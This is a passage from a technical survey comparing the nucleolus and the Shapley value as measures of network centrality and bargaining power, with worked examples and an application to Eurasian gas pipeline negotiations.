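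When the condition holds, a version of the painting algorithm finds the nucleolus in time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. Players also paint shortcuts that nobody will build, because the option of using them strengthens a player's bargaining position. In the two-player example, suppose player 2 can connect through player 1 but not the other way round, and player 2's direct link costs 2 instead of 3. The cheapest network still connects player 2 through player 1, at a total cost of 3, but the nucleolus changes from (1, 2) to (3/2, 3/2).

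### Helping the worst-off player instead

*Equitable Core Imputations via a New Adaptation of The Primal-Dual Framework* (Vazirani, 2024) proposes an alternative to the nucleolus that compares the payoffs of single players instead of the excesses of coalitions. Among core allocations, the leximin allocation makes the smallest payoff as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The leximax allocation makes the largest payoff as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. When players share a cost, the player who pays the most is worst off, so the leximax allocation protects that player.

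For assignment games, Vazirani gives fast algorithms for both allocations that do not need linear programming. The leximin algorithm starts from any core allocation and gradually raises the smallest payoffs while keeping the allocation in the core. Vazirani concludes that these allocations are better than the nucleolus, but the comparison favours them because one of its criteria is that a rule should try to equalise players' payoffs. Speed is not a reason to prefer them either, since Solymosi and Raghavan's algorithm for the nucleolus of an assignment game is also fast.

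In spanning tree games, the leximin and leximax allocations are both NP-hard to find. Gangam and colleagues prove this by modifying the exact cover network so that the proposed allocation charges everyone the same. They raise every link's cost and every player's payment by 1, then replace each player who pays k with k players joined by free links, who pay 1 each. If this equal split is in the core, it is both the leximin and the leximax allocation. An algorithm that finds either one would therefore solve the exact cover problem.

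Gangam and colleagues avoid this difficulty by searching only part of the core, called the Owen set. Every group of players needs at least one link that leads out of it towards the source. Suppose each group must pay a fee, which its members can split in any way. For each link, the fees of all the groups it leads out of can add up to no more than the link's cost. The Owen set consists of the allocations that cover the whole cost with such fees. The ellipsoid method can find the leximin and leximax allocations within this set in polynomial time. For flow games and, with a similar method, b-matching games, the same paper gives algorithms that do not need linear programming.

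The restriction can exclude the fairest core allocations. In one eight-player network, there is a core allocation in which three players pay 2 each, for a total of 6, and the others pay nothing. In the Owen set, those three players pay at most 5.5 in total.

Even when the whole core is easy to search, the leximin allocation protects groups less than the nucleolus does. In the matching game on a path of four nodes, it gives each node 1/2. The middle pair gets 1, which it could earn alone, while the nucleolus gives it 4/3. The leximin allocation also hides the advantage of the middle nodes. In the link-weight game on the star, it gives 3/4 to the centre and to each leaf, so it does not rank the nodes.

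### Does a low share mean a good position?

The row of three players shows how much the answer depends on the division rule. All four allocations in the table are in the core:

| Payments in the row | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's rule | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Leximin and leximax | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nucleolus | 5/3 | 5/3 | 8/3 |
| Shapley value | 4/3 | 11/6 | 17/6 |

Under Bird's rule, the player nearest the source pays the most. The Shapley value divides the cost of each link equally among the players who use it, so payments rise with distance from the source. Under the nucleolus, a also pays less than c, but a and b pay the same.

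A player's share under the nucleolus can also reflect how much others depend on them. In the star with links of cost 1 and one leaf as the source, the nucleolus of the standard tree game has the centre pay 1/3 and the other two leaves 4/3 each. Players can connect through the centre without its permission, so it pays less only because it is closer to the source. In the spanning tree game, a coalition without the centre must use direct links between leaves. If each of these links costs 2, the centre pays nothing and the leaves pay 3/2 each. If each costs 10, the leaves pay 11/2 each and the centre receives 8.

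The nucleolus also depends on whether others can replace a relay. In Paulusma's network, player 1 pays 10/3 when players 2 and 3 can connect to each other for 1. If that link costs 11, the nucleolus becomes (0, 6, 6).

But a player can also have a low share just because they are cheap to connect. Suppose we add to the star a player whose only useful link goes directly to the source and costs 0.2. In the standard tree game this player pays 0.2, less than the centre's 1/3, even though nobody else benefits from them.

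Players could instead be ranked by how much they save compared with connecting alone, but this can favour players far from the source, who have more to gain from sharing links. In the row, a saves only 7/3 while b and c save 10/3 each. In the spanning tree game on the star where links between leaves cost 2, the centre does save the most, with a saving of 1 compared with 1/2 for each of the two leaves and nothing for the added player. Both measures also depend on where the source is, so they describe a player's position relative to one supplier and not in the network as a whole.

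## Bargaining power in the Eurasian gas pipeline network

The trade in Russian gas provides some real payments to compare with the nucleolus, which the games so far rarely do, apart from the bargaining experiments. Most of this gas used to reach western Europe through pipelines across Ukraine or Belarus, and both countries bargained with Russia over transit fees and the price of the gas they imported. In January 2009 a dispute between Russia and Ukraine stopped deliveries on the main route for about two weeks.

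Several economists have modelled the Eurasian pipeline gas trade as a coalitional game between countries and interpreted each country's payoff as its bargaining power. Their data run from 2001 to 2019 and so predate large changes in the trade. Russia cut most of its pipeline deliveries to the European Union in 2022, explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipes that September, and transit of Russian gas through Ukraine ended at the start of 2025.

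### What a group of countries can earn

Hubert and Ikonnikova (2009), in *Investment Options and Bargaining Power the Eurasian Supply Chain for Natural Gas*, consider seven players: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Poland, Slovakia, Latvia and Lithuania. A journal published their study in 2011. A coalition's value is the largest yearly profit its members can make by selling Russian gas in north-western Europe:

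v(S) = max [ p(x)·x − C(x) − Σ Tᵢxᵢ ],

where xᵢ is the amount of gas sent through pipeline i, x is the total, p(x) is the price at which buyers take that total, C(x) is the cost of producing it, and Tᵢ is the cost of sending one unit through pipeline i. The coalition can use or build only pipelines that no outsider can block. Without Russia it has no gas to sell and is worth 0. The buyers are not players.

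No short formula gives these values, so one has to solve the problem again for every coalition. In the link-weight game, a new member only adds the weights of its links, but here a new member can change which pipelines the coalition uses, how much gas it sells and at what price. Russia alone would build Nord Stream, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea to Germany, and earn 57% of what all seven countries can earn together. Russia and Ukraine would modernise the old Ukrainian pipelines instead and earn 96%. Russia and Belarus would use the existing Belarusian pipeline, build a smaller Nord Stream and earn 72%.

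Hubert and Ikonnikova compute three versions of the game. In the first, coalitions can use only existing pipelines. In the second, they can also build new ones, which are ready immediately. In the third, new pipelines are ready after a delay of τ years. This version is a weighted average of the other two, with weight α = (1 + r)^(−τ) on the second, where r is the countries' discount rate. Their main case has a four-year delay and a discount rate of 10%, so α is about 0.68.

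The method assumes that a coalition's value does not depend on what outsiders do. In *Modelling transfer profits as externalities*, Csercsik, Hubert and colleagues (2019) point out that this assumption can fail under European Union rules, which require pipeline owners to carry other companies' gas for a regulated fee. Outsiders may then fill a pipeline that the coalition needs, or pay its members fees that exceed the cost of transport. The coalition's value then depends on how the outsiders group themselves, so a single number v(S) can no longer represent it.

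### Russia, Ukraine and Belarus

With existing pipelines only, and total profit set to 100, Russia and Ukraine can earn 92 together, Russia and Belarus can earn 51, and no other coalition missing one of these three countries earns more than these amounts. Russia's Shapley value is its average contribution over the six orders in which the three countries can join. It adds 100 in the two orders where it comes last, 92 when it comes second after Ukraine, 51 when it comes second after Belarus, and nothing when it comes first. The average is 343/6, or about 57.

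For the nucleolus, the excesses of Ukraine and of the coalition of everyone else add up to 100 − 51 = 49, so the smaller one is largest when the two are equal and Ukraine gets 24.5. By the same argument, Belarus gets half of 100 − 92, which is 4, and Russia gets the remaining 71.5. In the other two versions too, each transit country gets half of what the grand coalition would lose without it.

| Share of profit (%) | Russia | Ukraine | Belarus | Poland | Other three |
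|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pipelines: core | 43–100 | 0–49 | 0–8 | 0 | 0 |
| Existing pipelines: nucleolus | 71.5 | 24.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existing pipelines: Shapley value | 57 | 32 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| New pipelines at once: core | 88–100 | 0–8 | 0–4 | 0 | 0 |
| New pipelines at once: nucleolus | 94 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| New pipelines at once: Shapley value | 82 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Four-year delay: core | 75–100 | 0–20 | 0–5 | 0 | 0 |
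| Four-year delay: nucleolus | 87.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-year delay: Shapley value | 74.5 | 16.8 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The Shapley value lies outside the core in all three versions, because it gives Belarus or Ukraine more than the others would lose without that country.

Nord Stream also affects the two measures differently. Without Ukraine, the other players would build a pipeline through Belarus, Poland and Slovakia, and without Belarus, they would modernise the Ukrainian pipelines. Neither group would choose Nord Stream, which costs far more, so its availability does not affect the nucleolus. The Shapley value also counts small coalitions such as Russia alone, which is worth 57 with Nord Stream and nothing without it. Removing Nord Stream from the possible pipelines lowers Russia's Shapley share from 82% to 63%.

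Nord Stream loses its effect on the nucleolus only because cheaper alternatives exist. If it were the only pipeline anyone could add, the others could earn 72 without Ukraine instead of 51. Ukraine's share under the nucleolus would therefore fall from 24.5% to 14%, and Russia's would rise from 71.5% to 82%.

### Comparison with the agreements of 2001 and 2002

To test these predictions, Hubert and Ikonnikova estimated what the transit countries received under their agreements with Russia in 2001 and 2002. Ukraine got about 25 billion cubic metres (bcm) of gas a year for transit. Belarus got about $72 million a year in fees and could buy 10.3 bcm at Russia's low domestic price. Hubert and Ikonnikova counted price discounts as payment for transit and converted all payments into equivalent volumes of gas. With a middle estimate of Russia's costs, Ukraine received 17.0–22.4% of the gains and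 Belarus 5.7–6.5%.

The Shapley value with a four-year delay gives 16.8% and 6.5%, each at the edge of its range. The nucleolus gives 10% and 2.5%, well below both ranges. Hubert and Ikonnikova conclude that the Shapley value predicts bargaining power better than the nucleolus.

This evidence is only two numbers, and both depend on the model's assumptions. With a three-year delay for new pipelines and a discount rate of 5%, Ukraine's Shapley share falls to 12.8%. With a five-year delay and a rate of 15%, Belarus's share rises to 7.7%. The close match therefore depends on choosing a delay and a discount rate between these values. But the nucleolus doesn't match both countries' shares for any delay. It never gives Belarus more than 4%, and at a discount rate of 10% it gives Ukraine 17% only if the delay is longer than ten years.

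The estimate for Belarus is open to question because more than two thirds of it comes from discounted gas. If Russia gave the discount for political reasons, only the transit fees should count, and these are 1–2% of the gains, closer to the nucleolus than to the Shapley value. Hubert and Ikonnikova think political favours unlikely, because by 2001 the Russian government had adopted a commercial attitude to Belarus and Ukraine. Ukraine's share would still be about 17% without any discounts, so the same objection doesn't support the nucleolus in its case.

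The estimate for Belarus is also above the 5% the core allows. Hubert and Ikonnikova suggest this may explain why the countries struggled to reach a lasting settlement. If so, the core correctly identifies unstable divisions, even though the countries agreed to one.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the Shapley value here. Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel showed in 1996 that it is the outcome when an indispensable player bargains with each of the others separately and the parties can reopen any deal before carrying out their plans. Russia dealt with its transit countries in roughly this way. In the only similar test that Hubert and Ikonnikova mention, Littlechild and Thompson found in 1977 that landing fees at Birmingham Airport were close to the Shapley value but not to the nucleolus.

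### Three pipeline projects

*Pipeline Power* (Hubert and Cobanli, 2015) compares the measures using investments instead of payments. If a measure describes bargaining power correctly, countries should build a pipeline when their gain in power is worth more than the pipeline's cost. The figures below come from Cobanli's 2014 thesis, *An Application of Cooperative Game Theory*, which includes the joint study as a chapter.

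The model has 18 players and about 40 pipeline links, with data for 2009. The players include Russia, Norway, the transit countries, Turkey, suppliers around the Caspian Sea and in the Middle East, and eight regions of the European Union and its neighbours. Buyers are now players too, so a coalition's value is the benefit its members get from consuming gas minus the cost of producing and transporting it:

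v(S) = max [ Σ Bⱼ(fⱼ) − Σ Tᵢ(fᵢ) ],

where Bⱼ(fⱼ) is region j's benefit from consuming fⱼ and Tᵢ(fᵢ) is the cost of producing or carrying the amount fᵢ on link i. The maximum is over all flows on the links that the coalition can use, subject to two conditions: no link carries more than its capacity, and as much gas leaves each hub as enters it. With 18 players, this means solving 262,143 optimisation problems.

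Hubert and Cobanli set demand so that the existing network could already deliver all the gas worth delivering. A new pipeline therefore adds nothing to the total value, and a country can gain from it only if others lose. Besides Nord Stream, the study covers South Stream, from Russia under the Black Sea to Bulgaria and central Europe, and Nabucco, from the Caspian region and the Middle East through Turkey to Austria. The table gives the gains as lump sums in billions of euros, and the figures for South Stream and Nabucco are for a network that already includes Nord Stream.

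| Project | Cost | Gain under the Shapley value | Gain under the nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Stream | 15 | 50 for Russia and the German region | About 0 |
| South Stream | 30 | 17 for its backers | About 0 |
| Nabucco | 26.5 | 31 for Turkey, 8 for Azerbaijan, 8 for its EU backers | About 3 for Turkey |

Russia and its German partners finished Nord Stream in 2012. The backers of Nabucco gave up in 2013, and Russia dropped South Stream in 2014 and later built TurkStream, which has half of South Stream's capacity. The Shapley value fits this record well, but under the nucleolus nobody had a reason to build Nord Stream.

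### Why a new pipeline hardly changes the nucleolus

The demand figures in the thesis explain the result. In each region, the first unit of gas is worth €1,500 per thousand cubic metres more than it costs, and the last unit is worth exactly its cost. If a region consumes q bcm, gets q₀ of it from its own fields and other fixed sources, and buys the rest at cost, it gains

750·(q − q₀)²/q million euros a year.

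For the German region, q is 104.6 and q₀ is 23.7, so the gain is €46.9 billion, or 28.1% of the total surplus of €167 billion. The region's share under the nucleolus is also 28.1%. The formula reproduces the nucleolus shares of other importers too, such as France (11.2%) and Turkey (10.8%).

The nucleolus therefore divides the surplus almost as if everyone bought gas at cost in a perfectly competitive market. Russia gets only 0.8% and Norway 1.2%. Ukraine gets 8.4%, but nearly all of this is its benefit from the gas it consumes. It earns almost nothing from transit, so a pipeline around Ukraine can't save Russia much.

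The likely cause is Russia's spare capacity of about 100 bcm a year, which is slightly more than Norway's whole output. The others would lose little if Norway left, so Norway cannot claim much in the core. Any one importer can then threaten to leave Russia and buy from Norway. Norway could not supply all the importers at once, but the core's conditions apply to each breakaway coalition separately, so every importer can make this threat with the same Norwegian gas. In the earlier model, the nucleolus gave Russia most of the profit because Russia was the only supplier.

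The nucleolus looks even worse in a variant where each EU region can block gas that crosses its territory. Nord Stream then lowers Russia's share from 4.9% to 4.3%, although the pipeline reduces no coalition's value. Russia would have paid for a pipeline that weakened its own bargaining position. The next section discusses this failure of monotonicity.

Hubert and Cobanli conclude that the evidence on investment contradicts the nucleolus. But under both measures, the backers of South Stream and the EU backers of Nabucco would have gained less than their projects cost. The evidence against the nucleolus is therefore mainly the construction of Nord Stream, which may have another explanation. The model assumes that countries always cooperate efficiently, so it leaves out the risk that a dispute will stop deliveries. After the cut-offs of 2006 and 2009, a route that avoided Ukraine was valuable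 as insurance, regardless of how the countries divided their gains.

The Shapley gain also depends on the assumed value of gas, which Cobanli calls a bold assumption. If the first unit is worth €500 rather than €1,500 more than its cost, the gain to Russia and the German region falls from €50 billion to about €17 billion, barely more than the cost of Nord Stream. The ranking of the three projects stays much the same.

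### Nord Stream 2

*The impact of Nord Stream 2 on the European gas market bargaining* (Sziklai, Kóczy and Csercsik, 2020) studies a plan to double Nord Stream's capacity, using 2019 data. The game has 14 players, one of which represents liquefied gas arriving by ship. Each country needs a fixed amount of energy and must replace any gas it lacks with a source that costs $600 million per bcm, two to three times as much as gas. A coalition is worth what its members save by trading gas.

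The calculation serves the largest consumers first, to imitate long-term contracts. Each consumer takes the cheapest gas and pipeline capacity still available. A large consumer that joins a coalition can therefore take gas from a smaller one that is closer to the supplier. The extra transport can cost more than the new member saves, so the game is not always superadditive.

The table shows how payoffs change if the Ukrainian route closes, if Nord Stream 2 opens, or if both happen. "Russia" includes Belarus, Central Asia, Finland and the Baltic states, "Norway" includes Denmark, and "Germany" includes Switzerland.

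| Change in payoff (%) | Russia | Norway | Germany | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route closes: Shapley value | −12.1 | +28.5 | 0.0 | −71.8 |
| Route closes: nucleolus | +0.5 | +1,191.8 | −22.0 | −21.2 |
| Nord Stream 2 opens: Shapley value | +7.5 | −14.6 | +13.8 | −30.3 |
| Nord Stream 2 opens: nucleolus | +0.7 | −39.3 | +1.0 | −9.7 |
| Both: Shapley value | +0.8 | −2.0 | +23.8 | −69.9 |
| Both: nucleolus | −6.9 | +80.4 | +8.8 | −23.2 |

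The Shapley results match the politics of the time, when Russia and Germany supported the pipeline and Ukraine and Poland opposed it. Sziklai and colleagues find the nucleolus hard to interpret. Under it, closing the Ukrainian route raises Norway's payoff from $1.7 billion to about $21.5 billion and slightly raises Russia's.

The paper explains these swings by comparing the trade to a glove game, where the side with fewer gloves gets all the gains. Opening or closing a large pipeline can turn a surplus of gas into a shortage, which moves the gains from buyers to sellers. The core is empty in two of the four situations studied, so the nucleolus loses its main advantage there. The paper suggests that a version of the nucleolus that divides each coalition's excess by its number of members may work better.

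Large swings in payoffs can be realistic, however. In a shortage, every supplier who can still deliver gets a higher price. When Russia cut its deliveries in 2022, European gas prices and Norway's earnings from gas exports both reached record levels. The cut was much larger than the closure of one route, so it does not test the model directly, but it makes a steep rise in Norway's payoff more plausible than it seemed in 2020.

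## How the nucleolus behaves as a centrality measure

In one variant of the pipeline model, the nucleolus gave Russia a smaller share once Nord Stream existed, although the new pipeline lowered no coalition's value. Most users of a centrality measure would expect that a node never loses by gaining a useful link. Game theorists have studied such failures since 1974. Some are specific to the nucleolus, while others affect every rule that selects from the core.

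### When the total rises and a player loses

A rule is aggregate monotonic if no payoff falls when v(N) rises and all other values stay the same. The Shapley value has this property, because it divides any increase in v(N) equally. Megiddo showed in 1974 that the nucleolus lacks it. Britvin and Tarashnina, in *On Monotonicity of the SM-nucleolus and the α-nucleolus*, give the numbers of his nine-player example:

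- The trios {1, 2, 3} and {7, 8, 9} are worth 6 each, and so is every pair that joins player 1, 2 or 3 to player 4 or 5.
- The trio {4, 5, 6} is worth 9, and so is every coalition of 1, 2, 3 and 6 with one of 7, 8 and 9.
- All other coalitions are worth too little to matter.

When the total is 12, the prenucleolus gives players 4, 5 and 6 a payoff of 2 each and every other player 1. Raising the total to 13 lowers player 6's payoff to 17/9.

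The three trios {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} together contain each player once, and their values add up to 21. With a total of 12, their excesses add up to −9, so the smallest excess is at most −3. With a total of 13, it is at most −8/3. To reach this limit, each trio must gain exactly 1/3, so players 1, 2 and 3 gain 1/9 each on average. The pairs {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} must also gain at least 1/3 each, so player 4 must gain at least 2/9, and so must player 5. But {4, 5, 6} gains only 3/9 in total, so player 6 loses at least 1/9. The coalitions of 1, 2, 3 and 6 with one other player prevent a larger loss. This also changes the ranking, because player 6 no longer ties with players 4 and 5.

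The nucleolus cannot violate aggregate monotonicity in games with three players. *Considerations on the aggregate monotonicity of the nucleolus and the core-center* (Mirás Calvo, Quinteiro Sandomingo and Sánchez-Rodríguez, 2021) proves this directly, because an earlier paper had claimed the contrary. Hokari's *The nucleolus is not aggregate-monotonic on the domain of convex games* shows that violations can occur with four players, even in convex games, where the nucleolus is easiest to compute.

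The per capita nucleolus avoids this problem by dividing each coalition's excess by its number of players before comparing excesses. If v(N) rises by n units, paying everyone 1 more raises every coalition's excess per member by 1, which leaves the comparisons unchanged. Everyone therefore gains equally and the ranking stays the same. *Monotonicity and Weighted Prenucleoli* (Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter, 2020) proves that no other weighting of the excesses has this property.

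The per capita nucleolus can also rank nodes that the ordinary nucleolus ties according to the equal-split test. In the dual reach game on the star, suppose each leaf gets y and the centre gets 4 − 3y. A leaf's excess per member is y. The centre and two leaves together get 4 − y and are worth 2, so their excess per member is (2 − y)/3. These two excesses are equal at y = 1/2, where no other coalition has a smaller excess per member. The centre therefore gets 5/2 and each leaf gets 1/2, while the ordinary nucleolus gives every node 1.

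### When one coalition becomes more valuable

Coalitional monotonicity is a stronger requirement. If the value of one coalition rises and no other value changes, no member of that coalition should lose. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that with five or more players, no rule that selects a core allocation whenever the core is non-empty can satisfy this requirement. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998) extends the result to four players and shows that infinitely many core rules satisfy the requirement with three.

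*Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, by Izquierdo and Rafels, proves the four-player result with a family of matching games. The simplest is a ring in which players 1 and 2 are each linked to both 3 and 4, and each link is worth 1. The four players together are worth 2, and the nucleolus gives each of them 1/2.

If the value of {1, 2, 3} rises from 1 to 2, these three players can earn the whole total without player 4, so player 4 gets nothing in the core. Players 1 and 4 can still earn 1 together, so player 1 must get at least 1, and the same goes for player 2. These two payoffs use up the total, so the only core allocation is (1, 1, 0, 0). Player 3's payoff falls from 1/2 to 0, although player 3 belongs to the only coalition whose value rose.

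The same game shows that no other rule that always selects a core allocation is coalitionally monotonic either. If such a rule were coalitionally monotonic, player 3 would have received at most 0 before the change. Raising the value of each of the other three-player coalitions in turn gives the same limit for players 4, 1 and 2. The four payoffs would then add up to at most 0, but they must add up to 2. Adding players without links extends the result to larger games.

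Player 3's loss makes sense as an outcome of bargaining. Once the other three can do without player 4, player 4 will accept any offer, and player 3 has to compete with that. The result is much harder to defend as a measure of importance. The Shapley value, by contrast, raises player 3's score from 1/2 to 7/12 and lowers player 4's to 1/4. The game theorist Michael Maschler, quoted by Izquierdo and Rafels, concluded that for people who consider monotonicity essential, "the nucleolus is not a solution concept that you should recommend".

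The nucleolus does satisfy a weaker condition, which Zhou introduced in *A weak monotonicity property of the nucleolus* (1991). If only v(S) rises, the total payoff of the members of S does not fall. On the ring, the total for players 1, 2 and 3 rises from 3/2 to 2. The condition holds because a higher v(S) lowers the excess of S by the same amount at every allocation. This counts most against allocations that give S little, so none of them can become the new nucleolus. For ranking single nodes, however, the condition guarantees little, because any one member of S can still lose.

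Arin (2013), in *Monotonic core solutions*, asks when a core rule's violation of monotonicity is justified and proposes a new condition for core rules. The nucleolus and the per capita nucleolus both violate this condition too, even in convex games. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, describe the surplus distributor nucleolus, which shares each coalition's excess unequally among its members and is the only known core rule that is coalitionally monotonic on convex games.

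The most relevant condition for networks is Young's strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's payoff not fall if none of the player's marginal contributions falls. Tarkowski and colleagues interpret this as requiring a node to score higher in a network where its position is better. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, divides exactly v(N) and treats identical players equally.

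Suppose a group's value depends only on the links inside it and never falls when a link is added. A new link between i and j then changes only the values of groups that contain both. It can raise i's marginal contribution to a group that contains j, but it cannot lower i's marginal contribution to any group. The same holds for j. Neither player can therefore lose from the new link under the Shapley value, so the pipeline result for Russia could not have occurred under that measure.

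### How the two ends of a new link share its benefits

Myerson's fairness condition goes further and requires a new link to change the scores of its two ends by the same amount. The nucleolus satisfies this condition in the link-weight game, where each end gains half the weight of the new link, but not in the matching game.

The path a–b–c–d with unit links has nucleolus (1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and adding a link between a and c changes it to (1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 1/4). The largest matching still has two links, ab and cd, so in the core a and b share 1, and c and d share 1. The payoffs are therefore (x, 1 − x, y, 1 − y). The excess of {a, c} is x + y − 1, the excess of {b, c} is y − x, and the excess of d is 1 − y. The first two add up to 2y − 1, so the smaller of them is at most y − 1/2. The smallest of the three excesses is therefore at most the smaller of y − 1/2 and 1 − y, which has its maximum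 of 1/4 at y = 3/4. The excesses of {a, c} and {b, c} both equal 1/4 there only if x = 1/2.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus without the link a–c | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Nucleolus with the link | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Change | +1/6 | −1/6 | +1/12 | −1/12 |
| Shapley value without the link | 5/12 | 7/12 | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| Shapley value with the link | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
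| Change | +1/12 | −1/12 | +1/12 | −1/12 |

Under the nucleolus, a gains twice as much as c. Under the Shapley value, both gain 1/12.

The Shapley value is fair because it is additive, and additivity is the one condition in Shapley's 1953 theorem that the nucleolus violates. The new link raises the value of the coalition {a, c} from 0 to 1 and changes no other coalition's value. The new game is therefore the sum of the old game and a second game in which {a, c} is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Players a and c are interchangeable in the second game, so its Shapley value gives them the same amount. By additivity, each of them gains that amount from the new link. This argument does not apply to the nucleolus, because the nucleolus of a sum of two games need not be the sum of their nucleoli.

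This reasoning works for any value function that depends only on a group's members and the links among them. Skibski and colleagues show that it still works if the value also depends on the links among the nodes outside the group. A new link then changes only the values of groups that contain both of its ends or neither, so its ends are still interchangeable. They also prove the converse, that every fair centrality measure is the Shapley value of some game of this type.

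In the reach game, a group's value depends on links between members and outsiders, so the game is not of this type. This is why an isolated node's score fell when it joined the star, while the centre's score rose. Using the Shapley value is therefore not enough to make a measure fair.

No core rule can be fair in the matching game, even with three nodes. Suppose a and b are linked and c is isolated, so that a and b share 1 and c gets nothing. If b gains a link to c, the core gives 1 to b and nothing to a and c. The score of c has not changed, so under a fair rule b's cannot have changed either, and b must have had the full 1 from the start. But if a gains the link to c instead, the same argument shows that a had the full 1, which is impossible because a and b had only 1 to share.

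Fairness is not always desirable, though. Skibski, in *Vitality Indices are Equivalent to Induced Game-Theoretic Centralities*, considers it reasonable for measuring how well nodes keep a network connected, but points out that a link in a social network may help the person of lower standing more. This happens in the four-node example, where a starts with half of c's payoff and gains more than c. The opposite happens in the three-node example, where the nucleolus gives b a gain of 1/2 and the isolated newcomer nothing. The nucleolus therefore does not consistently favour the weaker end of a link, so this argument does not justify its unfairness.

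### Scores that measure the damage from removing a node

Skibski's paper connects fairness to an older idea in network science, which is to score a node by the damage its removal would do. A centrality measure F is a vitality index if some function f of networks satisfies

Fᵢ(G) = f(G) − f(G − i),

where G − i is the network G without node i. If f counts links, F is the degree. Flow betweenness is another example. There, f is the sum, over all pairs of nodes, of the largest number of routes between them that share no link. Closeness and the usual betweenness are not vitality indices for any f.

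Every vitality index is fair, meaning that adding a link between nodes i and j changes both their scores by the same amount. The difference between the two scores is f(G − j) − f(G − i), and neither of these smaller networks contains the link, so adding it leaves the difference unchanged. The nucleolus of the matching game is not fair, so it is not a vitality index. This means that no measure of a network's quality makes a node's nucleolus payoff always equal to the quality lost when the node leaves.

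Skibski proves that the vitality indices are exactly the measures one gets by applying the Shapley value to value functions that depend only on a group's own subgraph. The function f is usually not the value function itself but a weighted sum of the values of all groups:

f(G) = Σ [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] · v(S).

In the matching game on a path of three nodes, f is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3, and for two linked nodes it is 1/2. Removing the middle node leaves no links, so f falls by 2/3. Removing an end node leaves one link, so f falls by 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. These decreases are the nodes' Shapley values. Using the size of the largest matching as f would be too crude. On a path of four nodes, that size falls from 2 to 1 whichever node is removed, so all four would tie.

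*Group Vitality Indices* proves that each vitality index extends to groups in exactly one way, as f(G) − f(G − S), where f is the graph function behind the index and S is the group. A group's score is therefore the sum of its members' scores, each taken just before that member is removed, and the order of removal doesn't matter. On the path of three nodes, the Shapley scores of an end and the middle add up to 2/3 in either order. With the nucleolus, removing the end first gives 0 + 1/2, while removing the middle first gives 1 + 0. Anyone using the nucleolus to plan the removal of several nodes would therefore get a total that depends on the order.

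For vitality indices, the paper shows that scoring a given group takes polynomial time whenever scoring a node does, but that finding the highest-scoring group is NP-hard under mild assumptions.

### Which measures the nucleolus can produce

If the value function is unrestricted, the nucleolus can produce any centrality measure, because each group's value can be set to the sum of its members' scores. But the analyst then needs to know every score before defining the game, so the nucleolus adds nothing to the ranking.

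If we again require a group's value to depend only on its own subgraph, the division rule matters, because each rule can produce measures that the other cannot. A network's total score must then equal its value, so the totals on all networks determine the value function. For example, the Shapley scores of the matching game add up to the size of the largest matching on every network, so the only value function that fits them is the matching game itself. That game's nucleolus gives different scores, so the nucleolus rule cannot produce the Shapley scores. Conversely, the Shapley value cannot produce the nucleolus of the matching game, because that measure is unfair. Both rules can produce half the weighted degree, through the link-weight game.

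### The case for the nucleolus

The main theoretical argument for the nucleolus is a theorem that Sobolev proved in 1975. Calleja and colleagues state it for games whose players come from an infinite set of possible players. The prenucleolus is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

1. It selects exactly one allocation in every game.
2. Payoffs do not depend on the players' names.
3. Multiplying all values by a positive number multiplies all payoffs by it, and giving a player a fixed bonus in every coalition raises that player's payoff by the bonus.
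4. It has the reduced-game property.

The fourth condition concerns what happens when some players take their payoffs and leave. The remaining players, R, share what is left, and any smaller group T among them may hire any of the departed players at the payoffs they left with. In the reduced game, T is therefore worth

max [ v(T ∪ Q) − x(Q) ], where Q is any set of departed players.

The reduced-game property says that applying the rule to the reduced game gives every remaining player the same payoff as before.

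On the path with the added link, suppose a and b leave with 1/2 each, so that c and d share 1. Player c can get 1/2 without d by hiring a for 1/2 and forming a pair worth 1. Player d can get only 0 without c, because d has no link to a or b, and hiring both would cost 1 and earn 1. The nucleolus splits the remaining 1/2 equally between c and d, which gives 3/4 to c and 1/4 to d, as in the full game.

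This property is a strong argument for a rule that divides money, since no subgroup has a reason to reopen the division once others have left. It is a weaker argument for a centrality measure, because the reduced game is usually not a game of the same kind on a smaller network. For example, c alone is worth 1/2 in the reduced game, but no single player is worth 1/2 in a matching game. The property therefore does not guarantee that an analyst who cuts out part of a network will get the same scores.

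Consistency of this kind also does not single out the nucleolus. Iñarra and colleagues note that the Shapley value satisfies Sobolev's other three conditions, and that it satisfies the fourth under Hart and Mas-Colell's version of the reduced game. In that version, a group must work with all the departed players and pay them what the rule would give them in the resulting smaller game. The choice between the nucleolus and the Shapley value thus depends partly on whether groups may choose which departed players to work with. *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory* (Driessen 1991) reviews similar characterisations of the Shapley value, the prekernel, the prenucleolus and the core.

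In practice, stability lets an analyst rule out groups without computing their values. When the core is non-empty, the nucleolus gives every group at least its value, so the sum of the members' scores is an upper limit on that value. An analyst looking for groups worth at least a given amount can discard any whose scores add up to less. The Shapley value does not allow this. In the matching game on the star, the centre and one leaf are together worth 1, but their Shapley values add up to only 5/6. Any core allocation provides such limits, not just the nucleolus. The limits can also be very loose. In the dual reach game on the star, the three leaves' nucleolus scores add up to 3, although the leaves are together worth 0.

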